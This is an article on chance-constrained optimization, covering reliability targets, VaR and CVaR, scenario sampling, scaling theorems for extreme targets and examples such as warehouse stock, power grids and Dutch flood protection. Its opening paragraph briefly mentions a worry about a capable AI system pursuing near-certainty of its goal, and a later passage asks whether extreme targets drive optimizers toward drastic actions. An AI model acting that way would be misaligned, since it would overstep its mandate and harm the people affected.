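# Chance-constrained optimization and the effects of extreme reliability targets

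## Chance constraints and reliability targets

A chance constraint requires a condition to hold with at least a stated probability. For example, an electricity distributor may have to cover demand in 99.9% of hours, or an ambulance service may have to dispatch a vehicle within 15 minutes in 99% of emergencies. The planner looks for the cheapest plan that meets the requirement. Operations researchers have studied such problems since the 1950s, and people in finance and control engineering also use chance constraints. Some targets now run to 99.999% and beyond, where they can affect the choice of plan more than everything else in the problem. Writers on artificial intelligence have a related worry about what a capable system might do to become nearly certain of reaching its goal.

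### From a fixed requirement to a probable one

An optimizer is a procedure that searches a set of possible decisions for the one with the lowest cost. The decision is written x, such as the number of units to stock, and its cost is c(x). The decisions that meet every requirement form the feasible set. If a warehouse knows that orders will total exactly 100 units, any stock of 100 or more is feasible, and 100 is the cheapest.

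Now let demand be a random quantity, ξ, whose value is unknown when the order is placed, so 110 units may or may not be enough. Planning for the average leaves the warehouse short about half the time. Shapiro (2009), in *Stochastic Programming*, considers worst-case planning for a seller who knows only that demand lies between two bounds. If running short costs more than holding leftovers, the worst-case answer is to stock the upper bound, however unlikely demand is to reach it. If demand has no upper bound, no finite stock can cover the worst case.

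A chance constraint sits between the two. Deo and Murthy (2025), in *The Scaling Behaviors in Achieving High Reliability via Chance-Constrained Optimization*, state the general problem in this form:

minimize c(x) subject to P( gₖ(x, ξ) ≤ 0 for every k = 1, …, K ) ≥ 1 − α

Each function gₖ is positive when requirement k fails and zero or negative when it holds. The warehouse has a single requirement, and its function is the shortfall, g(x, ξ) = ξ − x. The permitted violation probability is α, and the reliability level is 1 − α. Engineers often count reliability in nines, so 99.9% is three nines (α = 0.001) and 99.999% is five.

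Suppose demand follows a normal distribution with mean 100 and standard deviation 10, and the stock must cover demand with probability at least 99%. A standard normal variable stays below 2.326 with probability 99%, so the stock must be at least 100 + 2.326 × 10, or about 123.3 units. Since every unit costs money and the model doesn't reward exceeding the target, the optimal stock is exactly this minimum. For a target of 99.999% (five nines), the multiplier rises to 4.265 and the minimum stock to about 142.6 units. If the building has room for only 140 units, filling it still leaves a shortage about once in 32,000 periods, so the five-nines problem has no solution.

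The letter α is easy to misread when moving between papers, because many authors use it for the probability of success. *Large Language Model-Based Automatic Formulation for Stochastic Optimization Models* (2025) uses α as the success probability in its formula but labels it the acceptable violation probability. A planner who followed the label and entered 0.01 would stock 76.7 units and run short 99% of the time.

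### Several requirements at once

Most real problems have more than one requirement, and it matters whether the probability applies to each one separately or to all of them together. Individual chance constraints give each requirement k its own level, P(gₖ(x, ξ) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − αₖ. A joint chance constraint, like the general formula above, bounds the probability that all the requirements hold at once.

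If ten depots have independent demands, each with the same distribution as the warehouse's, and each is stocked to 99%, all ten are in stock only 90.4% of the time. A joint target of 99% requires stocking each depot to about 99.9%, which takes 130.9 units per depot instead of 123.3. If the ten demands always rise and fall together, 123.3 units each are enough for the joint target too. A joint constraint therefore depends on how the random quantities move together, which is often the hardest thing to estimate, while an individual constraint needs only the distribution of its own condition. Sarykalin, Serraino and Uryasev (2008), in *Value-at-Risk vs. Conditional Value-at-Risk in Risk Management and Optimization*, say that modellers face a real difficulty in deciding whether to require 99% on one condition and 95% on another or a single level on both.

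Charnes, Cooper and colleagues (1972), in *Selected Recent Developments in Chance-Constrained Programming*, distinguish between constraints on the total probability, calculated before anything happens, and constraints on a conditional probability, calculated once some information has arrived. Suppose one week in a hundred is freezing and the forecast reveals which. A 99% constraint on the total probability lets a fuel supplier fail in every freezing week if it never fails in the others, whereas a 99% constraint conditional on the forecast requires it to be 99% reliable in freezing weeks too. The decision x can likewise be either a fixed quantity or a rule that sets each week's order based on what the planner has seen so far.

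### A limit, an objective or a price

There are two other common ways to specify that a plan should seldom fail. One is to make the probability of success the objective. Charnes and Cooper's school called this the P-model. In an example from Charnes and colleagues, the planner minimizes the probability that cost reaches a set level. An agent whose only aim is to make reaching its goal as likely as possible is a probability maximizer.

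Each extra unit lowers the chance of a shortage, so in the warehouse an optimizer with this objective keeps buying until an outside limit, such as a budget, stops it. With money for 110 units, it has an 84% chance of avoiding a shortage. With money for 151, it buys them all, even though the last unit lowers the chance of a shortage by only about one in nine million. The chance-constrained optimizer stops buying at 123.3 units, even if it has money left.

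The other way is to put a price on failure. In Shapiro's version a unit costs c in advance and b in an emergency order if stock runs out, and each leftover unit costs h to hold. The stock with the lowest expected total cost satisfies

P(ξ ≤ x) = (b − c) / (b + h)

When holding costs are zero, one more unit costs c for certain and saves b if demand exceeds x, so it is worth adding units until the probability of that excess falls to c/b. A reliability of 99% therefore corresponds to an emergency price 100 times the ordinary one. Five nines correspond to a price 100,000 times the ordinary one, and each further nine multiplies the ratio by ten. A firm that has picked a five-nines target because it sounds safe can check it by asking whether it would really give up 100,000 units of ordinary stock to avoid being one unit short.

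The penalty and the constraint give the same answer only while prices stay the same. If the ordinary price doubles and the emergency price does not, the penalty version gives 98% reliability and a stock of 120.5. The chance constraint still requires 123.3, whatever the prices, because no saving can justify even a slightly higher α. This rigidity is why people write requirements as constraints. It is also why extreme targets affect decisions so strongly. As α shrinks, fewer decisions satisfy the constraint, and cost affects only the choice among those.

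### Value-at-Risk, Conditional Value-at-Risk and tails

In finance, the loss exceeded with probability α is called the Value-at-Risk (VaR). With demand as the loss, the 123.3 units are the VaR at α = 1%. Sarykalin and colleagues show that a cap on VaR is equivalent to a chance constraint on losses. The probability of a loss above a given level is at most α exactly when the VaR is at or below that level.

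VaR marks where the worst 1% of cases begins but does not measure how bad they are. Conditional Value-at-Risk (CVaR) is the average loss in those cases. For the warehouse it is about 126.7 units, so when demand exceeds the stock of 123.3 units, the average shortfall is 3.4 units. A planner who wanted to cover the CVaR would order 126.7 units and meet demand 99.6% of the time.

The gap is small because the normal distribution has a light tail, meaning that the probability of extreme values falls exponentially fast, or nearly so. In a heavy tail, it falls only as a power law. Deo and Murthy describe both kinds with a tail index, γ. For large t, the probability that ξ exceeds t shrinks roughly like exp(−t^γ) in a light tail (γ = 2 for the normal distribution) and like t^(−γ) in a heavy one. Within either family, a smaller γ means a heavier tail.

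Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom has heavy tails, with γ = 3. If demand follows it instead of a normal distribution, with the same mean of 100 and standard deviation of 10, the chance of a shortage at a stock of 123.3 units rises only from 1% to 1.4%. At 150 units, shortages go from one in 3.5 million periods to about one in 620. The average demand in the worst 1% of cases rises from 126.7 to about 140. Distributions that are hard to tell apart at a 99% target can therefore give shortage probabilities that differ by a factor of thousands at the stock levels that extreme targets require.

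### Origins

The idea of limiting the chance of disaster is slightly older in finance than in operations research. In 1952 the economist A. D. Roy proposed a "safety-first" rule, by which an investor picks the portfolio least likely to end below a disaster level. The rule makes this probability the objective, but Roy assumed knowledge only of means and standard deviations, so he minimized an upper bound on it.

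Chance constraints proper originated in work on heating oil production. Charnes, Cooper and Symonds (1958), in *Cost Horizons and Certainty Equivalents*, studied how to schedule production when weather and demand are uncertain; Symonds worked for Esso Standard Oil. By the later account of Charnes and colleagues, the team first modelled the problem for Standard Oil of New Jersey as a game against nature, but this gave nature a "clairvoyant malevolence" that did not suit the weather. The company's policy was to supply all demand, which some weather would make impossible. The company had already failed to meet demand several times, and others had had to take extraordinary measures. The planners needed a way to write a policy that would hold "almost all, but not all, the time".

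Charnes and Cooper named the method and gave it a general treatment in *Chance-Constrained Programming* (1959). Miller and Wagner studied joint constraints in 1965 for random quantities that are independent of one another. In 1970, András Prékopa extended the theory to quantities that depend on one another, as the demands on neighbouring depots usually do.

### Where the targets have many nines

Theory gives little help with the number itself. Sarykalin and colleagues remark that modellers have little guidance on what level to set. In practice it comes from regulators, contracts and technical standards, and some of the values are very small. Blanchet, Jorritsma and Zwart (2024), in *Optimization Under Rare Events*, collect these:

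| Setting | Event to keep rare | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Investment-grade bond portfolios | Default | About 10⁻⁴ |
| Ultra-reliable 5G links | Communication failure | At most 10⁻⁵ |
| European power grid | Too little reserve | Below 10⁻⁵ |
| Aircraft control and bridge design | Dangerous rare event | Below 10⁻⁹ in some cases |

The bond figure is an observed default rate, whereas the 5G figure is a design target. Blanchet and colleagues cite a 2008 report of the US House of Representatives on municipal bonds for the default rate. The next generation of mobile networks may have a tighter target than 5G. The ITU, the United Nations agency for telecommunications, lists reliabilities between 1 − 10⁻⁵ and 1 − 10⁻⁷ as research targets for that generation.

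The grid figure depends heavily on the unit of time. Operators keep reserve power ready to steady the grid's frequency when supply and demand differ. *Methodology for performing the probabilistic dimensioning of FCR in CE synchronous area*, a consultation by ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, quotes an EU rule that reserves may be insufficient no more than "once in 20 years". Operators mostly buy reserves by the hour, and 20 years contain about 175,000 hours, so the rule allows a probability of roughly 6 × 10⁻⁶ per hour. Per year, it allows about 5%, or 95% reliability. An older type of requirement, which doesn't use probability, exists alongside this rule. ARERA (2025), the Italian energy regulator, describes a fixed "reference incident" for continental Europe, a sudden imbalance of 3,000 megawatts in either direction.

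Aviation regulators set stricter limits on failures that cause more harm. According to the International Federation of Airworthiness, the European rules for vertical take-off aircraft limit catastrophic failures in one category of aircraft to 10⁻⁹ per flight hour, but allow minor failures once in a thousand flight hours. At the stricter rate, a single aircraft would fly continuously for about 114,000 years, on average, before a catastrophic failure. *System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), exempts certain evacuation equipment from such calculations because too many factors can lead to an evacuation to determine its probability. For that equipment, the FAA accepts particular design features or specific reliability demonstrations instead.

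### What an extreme target might change

Deo and Murthy ask how much capacity an electricity distributor must add to cut the chance of shedding too much demand from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2,000. Their question covers only one response to a stricter target, which is to add more of what the distributor already has. An investor under the same pressure may take a smaller stake. In the earlier example, the warehouse has room for 140 units, but a five-nines target calls for 142.6. The firm could build an extension, or do something it would never have considered at 99%, such as buying a competitor for its stock. It could also agree contracts with customers that even out their orders. If these brought the standard deviation down from 10 to 9, the requirement would fall to 138.4 units, which fit in the existing building.

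In the formula, the extension is a larger x of the familiar kind, while the takeover moves x to a distant part of the set of possible decisions. The contracts change P, which the standard formulation treats as fixed. Researchers call this dependence of P on the decision "decision-dependent uncertainty". As the permitted failure rate approaches zero, does the optimizer use more resources, take more drastic actions, or change the distribution it faces?

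## How chance-constrained problems are solved

The single-warehouse problem takes one line of arithmetic because it has one decision, one requirement and a known normal distribution. Larger problems are hard because the feasible set can be nonconvex and the probability of a violation can be difficult to compute. Solvers therefore often replace the chance constraint with a stricter condition that a computer can handle. The resulting plan is more cautious than the target requires, sometimes far more so when α is small.

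### Why the problem is hard

Optimization is easiest when the feasible set is convex, meaning that any mixture of two feasible plans is also feasible. If the cost is convex too, a search that keeps making small improvements ends at the cheapest plan. Chance constraints can make the feasible set nonconvex. Suppose two depots each need 100 units in an ordinary week, but in 1% of weeks the first needs 200, and in another 1% the second does. Under a joint target of 99%, the firm can stock 200 units at the first and 100 at the second, or the reverse. An even mixture of these plans, with 150 at each depot, runs short in both kinds of unusual week, or 2% of the time. If storage is cheaper at the second depot, a search that starts from 200 and 100 never reaches the cheaper plan of 100 and 200, because every small reduction in stock violates the constraint.

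In effect, the planner chooses which cases to leave uncovered. With 1,000 equally likely cases and α = 1%, there are about 2.6 × 10²³ ways to choose the ten. Jiang and Chen (2026) point out in *Tightening CVaR Approximations via Scenario-Wise Scaling for Chance-Constrained Programming* that such problems are NP-hard even when every requirement is linear, so no known algorithm solves all large instances in reasonable time.

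Computing the probability for a single plan can be just as hard. *Convex Approximations of Chance Constrained Programs* (Nemirovski and Shapiro, 2006) gives the example of a weighted sum of independent, uniformly distributed quantities. No efficient algorithm can compute to high precision the probability that the sum stays below a limit unless P = NP, meaning that every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. The usual alternative is Monte Carlo simulation, which draws random cases and counts the failures. Estimating a violation probability of 10⁻⁵ to within about 10% takes some ten million draws, and a search may have to test thousands of plans.

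Some problems avoid one of these difficulties. Prékopa showed that the feasible set is convex when stocks only have to cover random demands from a family of distributions that includes the normal. The planner still has to compute the joint probability. Nemirovski and Shapiro call the combination of a convex feasible set and an easily computed probability a "rare commodity".

### An exact formula for normal uncertainty

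A linear requirement with normally distributed coefficients has both properties. Let xᵢ be the money an investor puts into asset i, ξᵢ the random loss per euro, and b the largest tolerable loss. The requirement is P(ξᵀx ≤ b) ≥ 1 − α, where ξᵀx = ξ₁x₁ + … + ξₙxₙ is the total loss. Stanford's *Chance Constrained Optimization*, a set of lecture slides, shows how to remove the randomness:

1. If ξ is normal with mean μ and covariance matrix Σ, the total loss is also normal, with mean μᵀx and standard deviation √(xᵀΣx).
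2. The probability of staying within the limit is therefore Φ((b − μᵀx) / √(xᵀΣx)), where Φ is the standard normal distribution function.
3. This is at least 1 − α exactly when

μᵀx + Φ⁻¹(1 − α) √(xᵀΣx) ≤ b

The last line is the deterministic equivalent of the chance constraint. It requires the expected loss plus a safety margin, which is a multiple of the standard deviation, to stay within the limit. The warehouse rule, mean demand plus 2.326 standard deviations, is a special case. For α up to 50%, the condition is convex and standard solvers can handle it directly.

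The slides apply the formula to ten assets, with the chance of losing money capped at 5%. The best portfolio has an expected return of 7.51%. Without the cap, the best expected return is 10.66%, but the chance of a loss rises to 20.3%.

A stricter target changes only the multiplier, which rises to just 5.998 at nine nines (0.999999999). The problem gets no bigger, and the method adds no conservatism. But the formula assumes a normal tail, and according to the slides, a level of 0.999 is "meaningless" unless the modeller is sure about the tails.

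### The CVaR approximation

For other distributions, a common approach is to require the CVaR of the constraint function g, not just its VaR, to be at most zero. R. Tyrrell Rockafellar and Stanislav Uryasev proposed this, and Nemirovski and Shapiro derived it from a simple bound on the violation probability.

That probability is the average of a step function, which equals 1 when g is positive and 0 otherwise. The step is what destroys convexity. Nemirovski and Shapiro replace it with a ramp, max(0, 1 + g/t), where t is any positive number. The ramp is never below the step, so its average is never below the violation probability. If the average of the ramp is at most α, the chance constraint must hold. Choosing the most favourable t and rearranging gives

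CVaR(g(x, ξ)) = min over τ of { τ + (1/α) E[max(0, g(x, ξ) − τ)] } ≤ 0

The minimum occurs where τ equals the VaR. The CVaR condition is safe because the average of the worst α share of cases can't be lower than the VaR, the point where that share begins. If the average is at or below zero, the VaR is too, which is what the original chance constraint requires. When g is convex in x, the CVaR condition is also convex.

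Nemirovski and Shapiro also proved that no other convex function does better than the ramp in this construction, but the average of the ramp can be hard to compute. When the random quantities are independent, they replace the ramp with an exponential function, which gives a more cautious plan but is often much easier to evaluate. The size of the resulting problem doesn't depend on α, so it remains usable at very small failure rates.

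A plan that meets the CVaR condition is usually more reliable than the planner required. Another example in the Stanford slides has five decisions, ten random requirements and a reliability target of 90%. The CVaR plan met all the requirements in 96% of test cases. A plan based on the averages earned more than twice the revenue but met all the requirements in only 3% of cases.

How much this extra caution reduces profit as α goes to zero depends on the tail. Blanchet and colleagues studied problems in which a planner maximizes profit while keeping losses within a limit. Under light tails, the profit from the CVaR plan divided by the best attainable profit tends to 1, because the overshoot in a failure shrinks relative to the limit and the average bad case ends up close to the mildest one. The warehouse shows the same pattern. The CVaR stock exceeds the required stock by 3.4 units at 99% but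 by only 2.1 at 99.999%. At both targets, however, the CVaR plan fails only about 38% as often as the constraint permits, so it remains more reliable than required.

Under heavy tails, the overshoot grows in proportion to the limit. If losses follow a power law with tail index γ, the average loss beyond a high threshold v is v × γ/(γ − 1). An investor who must keep this average within the limit, rather than just the threshold, has to cut the stake to a fraction 1 − 1/γ of what the chance constraint allows. Blanchet and colleagues proved that, as α goes to zero, the profit falls to the same fraction of the attainable profit. This fraction is two thirds for γ = 3 and one third for γ = 1.5.

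Jiang and Chen reduce this loss by multiplying g by a positive factor in the cases where the plan succeeds. This leaves the chance constraint unchanged, because it depends only on whether g is positive in each case. CVaR also depends on the size of g, so a large factor adds slack in the successes that can offset the failures in the CVaR average. Suppose there are six equally likely cases, the best plan fails in two of them, and α is 5/12. The worst 5/12 of probability then covers both failures and half of one success, so enough slack in the successes brings the average down to zero. If α is exactly 1/3, the worst 1/3 contains only the two failures, and scaling the successes can't help.

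With suitable factors the method can recover the true optimum, but finding the best factors is again NP-hard, so Jiang and Chen use heuristics. These improved on plain CVaR by an average of 1.41% on a set of joint constraints and 5.25% on a portfolio problem. Jiang and Chen tested α from about 5% to 30%, and in the portfolio problem the gain fell from about 9% at the loosest target to 2.4% at the strictest. The method also needs a finite list of cases. With fewer than 100,000 equally likely cases, a five-nines constraint allows none of them to fail.

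### The scenario approach

In the scenario approach, the planner draws N random cases, ξ¹ to ξᴺ, and looks for the x that minimizes the objective while satisfying g(x, ξⁱ) ≤ 0 in every case. If g is convex in x, the new problem is also convex. The planner needs only a way to sample from the distribution, not a formula for it.

An unlucky sample may contain too few bad cases, so the guarantee involves a second probability, β, the chance that the sample produces a plan that misses the target. Blanchet and colleagues quote a formula that Giuseppe Calafiore and Marco Campi published in 2006. For d decision variables, it is enough to take

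N = (2/α) ln(1/β) + 2d + (2d/α) ln(2/α)

For ten variables and β = 1%, the required number of samples is 11,538 at α = 0.01 and about 25.3 million at α = 0.00001. Every sample adds at least one constraint to the optimization problem. Raising the confidence takes far fewer extra samples than lowering α. At α = 0.01, cutting β from 1% to one in a million adds only 1,842 samples.

In the warehouse, covering every sample means stocking the largest demand drawn. With one variable, the formula gives 1,983 samples at 99%, and their maximum is typically about 133.9 units, although 123.3 would meet the target. At five nines, it gives 3.4 million samples and a stock of about 150.6 units, although 142.6 would be enough. The typical plan fails about 29 times less often than permitted at 99%, and about 49 times less often at five nines. Drawing fewer samples is risky because, with only 1/α of them, the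 stock chosen would be too low to meet the target about 37% of the time.

Blanchet and colleagues state that, with the standard sample size N, profit as a fraction of the optimum tends to zero as α does. This is right for heavy tails, where the largest loss in a sample grows as a power of N. An investor facing power-law losses with γ = 3 would typically take 33% of the optimal stake at α = 1% and 27% at α = 0.001%. They make the same claim for light tails, but their own growth rates imply that the fraction then tends to 1, because the largest loss depends on ln N, which the surplus samples barely change.

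With heavy tails, the scenario solution also depends on which sample is drawn. Blanchet and colleagues show that, even after rescaling, the solution stays random however large the sample. With γ = 3, if many investors each drew their own sample, the largest stake in the middle half would be about 1.7 times the smallest, and more data would not narrow that range.

### Sampling for rare failures

Most samples are useless at extreme targets because no sensible plan would fail in them. *Efficient Scenario Generation for Heavy-tailed Chance Constrained Optimization* (Blanchet, Zhang and Zwart, 2020) presents a method that samples only from a region containing every case in which a plausible plan could fail. Suppose the warehouse manager knows that a 99% target needs more than 120 units. Demands up to 120 make up 97.7% of all draws and can't cause a shortage. A plan can fail in up to 44% of the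 remaining 2.3% and still meet the target, and a small sample is enough to check a failure rate that high. For heavy-tailed problems with suitable structure, the region can shrink in proportion to α, so the number of samples stays bounded as α goes to zero. In an example with 15 variables and α = 0.001, the method needs 2,000 samples, while the standard formula gives more than 200,000. The cost stays within a constant factor of the optimum, but the planner must know enough about the tail to construct the region and sample from it.

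*Decision-Scaled Scenario Approach for Rare Chance-Constrained Optimization* (Choi, Deo and colleagues, 2026) uses ordinary samples and scales the decision. In the simplest case, the planner solves the scenario problem for a looser target and multiplies the answer by a factor s, such as 1.2. If the tail falls like exp(−t^γ), multiplying a threshold by s changes an exceedance probability p to roughly p raised to the power s^γ. For a normal tail (γ = 2) and s = 1.2, this approximation reduces a failure rate of 0.83% to about 0.1%. The method therefore needs only enough samples for the looser target. It doesn't cover power-law tails of the form t^(−γ), where the same scaling only divides the probability by s^γ.

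The table gives sample sizes for ten variables and β = 1%. The middle row uses a tighter version of the classical formula, (2/α)(ln(1/β) + d), which Choi and colleagues take as their baseline.

| Method | α = 0.01 | α = 0.00001 |
|---|---|---|
| Calafiore–Campi formula | 11,538 | 25.3 million |
| Tighter classical formula | 2,922 | 2.9 million |
| Decision scaling (s = 1.2, normal tail) | 716 | About 87,000 |

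Choi and colleagues tested milder scaling on three benchmarks, with a limit of one hour per run. In one, with five variables and three joint requirements, the classical approach found no feasible solution at α = 0.00001 in any of 100 trials, while the scaled version solved all 100. Its plans were slightly more cautious than the classical ones when both methods worked. The guarantee holds only in the limit as α goes to zero, so a plan for a particular target still needs checking. Choi and colleagues checked each of their plans for 99.999% reliability with a billion fresh samples.

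### Caution from the target and caution from the method

An overly conservative plan may result from the reliability target, the solution method or both. The next table compares the methods at 99.999% reliability for the warehouse with normally distributed demand and for an investor with power-law losses.

| Method | Warehouse stock | Investor's stake (γ = 3), share of optimum |
|---|---|---|
| Exact solution | 142.6 | 100% |
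| CVaR | 144.8 | 67% |
| Scenario approach, standard sample size | About 150.6 | About 27% |

Tightening the target from 99% to 99.999% raises the exact stock by 19.3 units, and the scenario approach adds about 8 more. For the investor, the same tightening cuts the optimal stake to a tenth of its original size. The scenario approach cuts it further, to roughly a thirty-sixth of the original, which removes more than two thirds of the stake that the tighter target allows. Someone who saw only the final stake might attribute the whole reduction to the target.

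The investor can check whether the plan's caution comes from the target α or from the solution method by estimating the finished plan's violation probability. If the estimate is close to α, the caution comes from the target. If it is 50 times smaller, the method has added caution, and the investor can raise the stake until the estimate reaches α. This works only if the model of the distribution's tail is right.

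## What each further nine costs

Even an exact solution can change a little or a great deal when the target tightens. When the target rises from two nines to five, the warehouse with normal demand adds only 16% to its stock, but the investor with power-law losses (γ = 3) cuts the stake by nine tenths. Deo and Murthy proved a theorem that gives, for both cases, the rate at which the optimal plan grows or shrinks as α goes to zero.

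### The scaling theorem

The rate depends partly on the size of the events the plan has to withstand. Let s be the VaR of the uncertain quantity, the level it exceeds with probability α. If a problem has several uncertain quantities, s is the VaR of the one with the heaviest tail. As α falls, s rises slowly if the tail is light and quickly if it is heavy.

The rate also depends on how much the decision must change to cope with larger events. Deo and Murthy describe this with an exponent, r. If a decision copes with every event up to some size, multiplying that decision by t^r makes it cope with events up to t times as large.

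- In the warehouse, r = 1, because covering twice the demand takes twice the stock.
- For an ambulance service that is unsure how much traffic will slow its vehicles, r = 2. With x stations spread evenly over a city, the distance to the nearest one shrinks only with the square root of x. Keeping the same response time when traffic moves at half the speed therefore takes four times as many stations.
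- For an investor with a limit on losses, r = −1. If the loss per euro doubles, halving the stake keeps the total loss the same.

Suppose also that the cost is proportional to the size of the decision. Then, as α goes to zero,

optimal cost ≈ v* × s^r and optimal decision ≈ x* × s^r

The constants v* and x* depend on the prices, the constraints and the joint distribution of the uncertain quantities, but not on α. The ratio of the two sides tends to 1. For the single warehouse, the formula is exact at every α because the optimal stock is s. The theorem extends this pattern to problems with many decisions and joint constraints.

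The proof multiplies any reference plan x by t^r, so that it copes with events t times as large. Under a heavy tail, the scaled plan's probability of failure is roughly G(x) × P(ξ > t), where G(x) measures how exposed the reference plan is. Setting t = s makes P(ξ > t) equal to α, so the requirement that the failure probability be at most α becomes G(x) ≤ 1. The remaining problem, to minimize cost subject to G(x) ≤ 1, does not depend on α, and its solution is x*. Under a light tail, the same argument works with the logarithms of the probabilities.

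As the reliability target approaches 100%, tightening it further changes the plan's size but not its proportions. If the best plan at high reliability puts 60% of capacity in one factory and 40% in another, adding more nines barely changes that split. This lets Choi and colleagues solve the problem for a looser target and scale up the answer.

The theorem also limits the effect of dependence between uncertain quantities, because the growth rate s^r comes from the tail of each quantity taken separately and dependence affects only the constants. When demand at the ten depots is normally distributed, independent demands require 7.6 more units per depot than perfectly dependent ones at a joint target of 99%, but only 4.9 more at five nines. With power-law demand and γ = 3, independent depots need roughly 2.2 times as much stock as perfectly dependent ones, and this ratio is about the same at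 any strict target. A planner who misjudges the dependence stocks too much or too little by a bounded factor, but misjudging the tail of a single demand is worse because the error grows with every nine.

The theorem applies only when the planner increases reliability by doing more of the same. It assumes that the decision can be scaled up indefinitely, so it doesn't cover a building with room for only 140 units. It also assumes that no finite plan can eliminate the risk and that the distribution of ξ stays fixed whatever the planner does.

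### Stock levels from two to six nines

The table gives the exact stock for three distributions of demand, all with a mean of 100 units. The normal distribution and Student's t also share a standard deviation of 10 units, so they differ only in shape. The last column uses the Pareto form that Deo and Murthy used in their tests, P(ξ > x) = (1 + x/200)⁻³. Its standard deviation is 173 units, so even its 99% stock is high.

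| Reliability | Normal | Student's t (γ = 3) | Pareto (γ = 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 123.3 | 126.2 | 728 |
| 99.9% | 130.9 | 159.0 | 1,800 |
| 99.99% | 137.2 | 228.2 | 4,109 |
| 99.999% | 142.6 | 376.7 | 9,083 |
| 99.9999% | 147.5 | 696.4 | 19,800 |

With normal demand, each further nine requires less extra stock than the one before, with the third adding 7.6 units and the sixth 4.9. With Pareto demand, the required stock rises elevenfold between three and six nines, and the sixth nine adds more units than the first five together. With Student's t demand, the required stock starts close to the normal figure and ends nearly five times higher. The safety margin in this case, meaning the stock above average demand, more than doubles with each nine.

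Under a power-law tail, each further nine multiplies s by about 10^(1/γ), which is 2.15 for γ = 3. Under a light tail, s grows roughly like the number of nines raised to the power 1/γ, so each nine adds the same amount to s for an exponential tail (γ = 1) and less each time for a normal tail.

Deo and Murthy ask about halving the failure rate from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2,000. For the warehouse, this takes 2 more units (an increase of 1.5%) if demand is normal, and 520 more (29%) if demand is Pareto.

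### What twice the budget buys

The theorem can also be read in the other direction, starting from a budget. Deo and Murthy calculate the lowest violation probability, α′, that a planner can reach by spending twice the optimal cost for α. When r is positive, to leading order,

α′ = α / 2^(γ/r) under a heavy tail, and α′ = α^(2^(γ/r)) under a light one

For r = 1 and a Pareto tail with γ = 3, doubling the budget cuts violations eightfold, from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 8,000. For a normal tail, γ = 2 and the exponent is 4, so the same doubling cuts violations from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 10¹².

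At ordinary failure rates these figures are only approximate. With the Pareto demand in the table, doubling the stock from 1,800 to 3,600 units gives shortages once in 6,859 periods, close to the predicted 8,000. The prediction is less accurate for normal demand, where doubling a safety margin of 3.09 standard deviations to 6.18 gives about 1 failure in 3 billion, about 300 times the predicted rate. But doubling the warehouse's whole stock, from 130.9 units to 261.8, reduces shortages far more than the formula predicts, because 100 of the original units only cover average demand. The new stock is 16 standard deviations above the mean, and the calculated chance of a shortage is below 10⁻⁵⁸. At that level, a fire or theft is far more likely than high demand to empty the warehouse.

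### A test on a transport network

To test how well the theorem works at realistic targets, Deo and Murthy simulated a network in which 5 factories supply 50 distribution centres over 100 routes. The planner chooses the capacity of each factory and the quantity to ship along each route, and pays for both. They drew the prices and average demands at random and made the demands independent. The joint constraint required a probability of at least 1 − α that all 50 centres receive enough to meet their demand.

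Deo and Murthy studied the problem under four demand distributions with increasingly heavy tails. Two were Weibull distributions, whose tails fall like exp(−t^γ). The others were a gamma distribution, whose tail is close to exponential, and a Pareto distribution with γ = 3. They compared the optimal cost at different targets with the predicted growth rate. With gamma demand, each additional nine raised the cost by nearly the same amount. The cost rose more steeply with the heavier-tailed Weibull distribution than with the lighter one. The joint problem with Pareto demand was too hard to solve exactly, so they calculated upper and lower bounds on the cost, which also grew as predicted.

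The theorem predicted the growth rate better than the level of cost. Under the joint constraint, the actual cost differed noticeably from v* × s^r, but the gap narrowed when each centre had its own constraint. This is because, under the joint constraint, 50 equally reliable centres can each fail with a probability of only about α/50. With an exponential tail, this raises the stock at each centre by 57% at three nines and by 28% at six. v* omits this extra cost because it vanishes in the limit, but it does so slowly. A planner can therefore use the theorem to estimate how much the next nine will add, but should be wary of using it to set the whole budget.

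The test supports the mathematics at finite values of α, but it can't show which kind of tail real demand has, because it assumed that the planner knew the distributions.

### Reaching the target by doing less

When r is negative, s^r shrinks as s grows, and the optimizer becomes more reliable by using less. Blanchet and colleagues found the rate for an investor who divides money among risky holdings to maximize profit, subject to a limit on total losses. Holding nothing is always safe in their model, but it also earns nothing. The best attainable profit falls in proportion to 1/s:

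profit ∝ (ln 1/α)^(−1/γ) under a light tail, and profit ∝ α^(1/γ) under a heavy one

These are again leading-order rates. For a single holding whose losses are normally distributed around zero, the exact stake at six nines is 65% of the stake at three. If the losses follow a power law instead, it is 10% with γ = 3 and 1% with γ = 1.5. The stake is positive for any α above zero, but it becomes arbitrarily small as α approaches zero.

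As α falls, the holdings all shrink, and the ratio between them depends on the tail. Suppose an investor can hold two independent, equally risky assets, one of which earns twice as much per euro as the other. The limiting problems of Blanchet and colleagues imply that, under a normal tail, the investor should hold twice as much of the higher-earning asset. Under a power law with γ = 3, the ratio is only 1.4 to 1. For Weibull tails heavier than the exponential, the two holdings are equal. In that case a disastrous combined loss nearly always comes from one asset alone, so each holding can be almost as large as if the other did not exist. Blanchet and colleagues warn against using this last limit directly as a plan. With n such assets, it would fail about n times as often as α permits.

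Deo and Murthy analyse a version with a safe asset, where the investor must earn at least a stated minimum return. Suppose the safe asset pays 3%, the minimum is 2%, and the risky asset's return is normal with a mean of 7% and a standard deviation of 15%. The investor can put 3.2% of the money into the risky asset at two nines and 1.5% at six nines. The average return falls only from 3.13% to 3.06%, because nearly all the money was already in the safe asset.

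This retreat works only because the safe asset alone meets the requirement, a condition that Deo and Murthy state. If the investor had to earn 4%, holding only the safe asset would always fail. Without borrowing, the most reliable plan would be to put everything into the risky asset, which would succeed 58% of the time. No plan would meet a target of even one nine. An extreme reliability target therefore makes an optimizer do less only if doing nothing counts as success, as it does for a robot that avoids collisions by standing still.

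### The cost of Dutch flood protection

Researchers have estimated the cost of making flood protection ten times more reliable across most of the Netherlands. Dikes, dams and dunes protect 53 large areas, and when Kind and other researchers studied them, the law set flood protection standards from 1 in 1,250 to 1 in 10,000 per year. In 2008 a government committee recommended making every standard at least ten times stricter, without an analysis of costs and benefits.

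Kind (2014), in *Economically efficient flood protection standards for the Netherlands*, modelled flood probability as falling exponentially with dike height, so each tenfold reduction takes the same extra height. The cost of each reduction still rises somewhat, because each centimetre costs more on a dike that has already been raised. A large part of the cost of each project is fixed, so frequent small increases are wasteful. Kind found that the best single project usually reduces the flood probability by close to a factor of ten.

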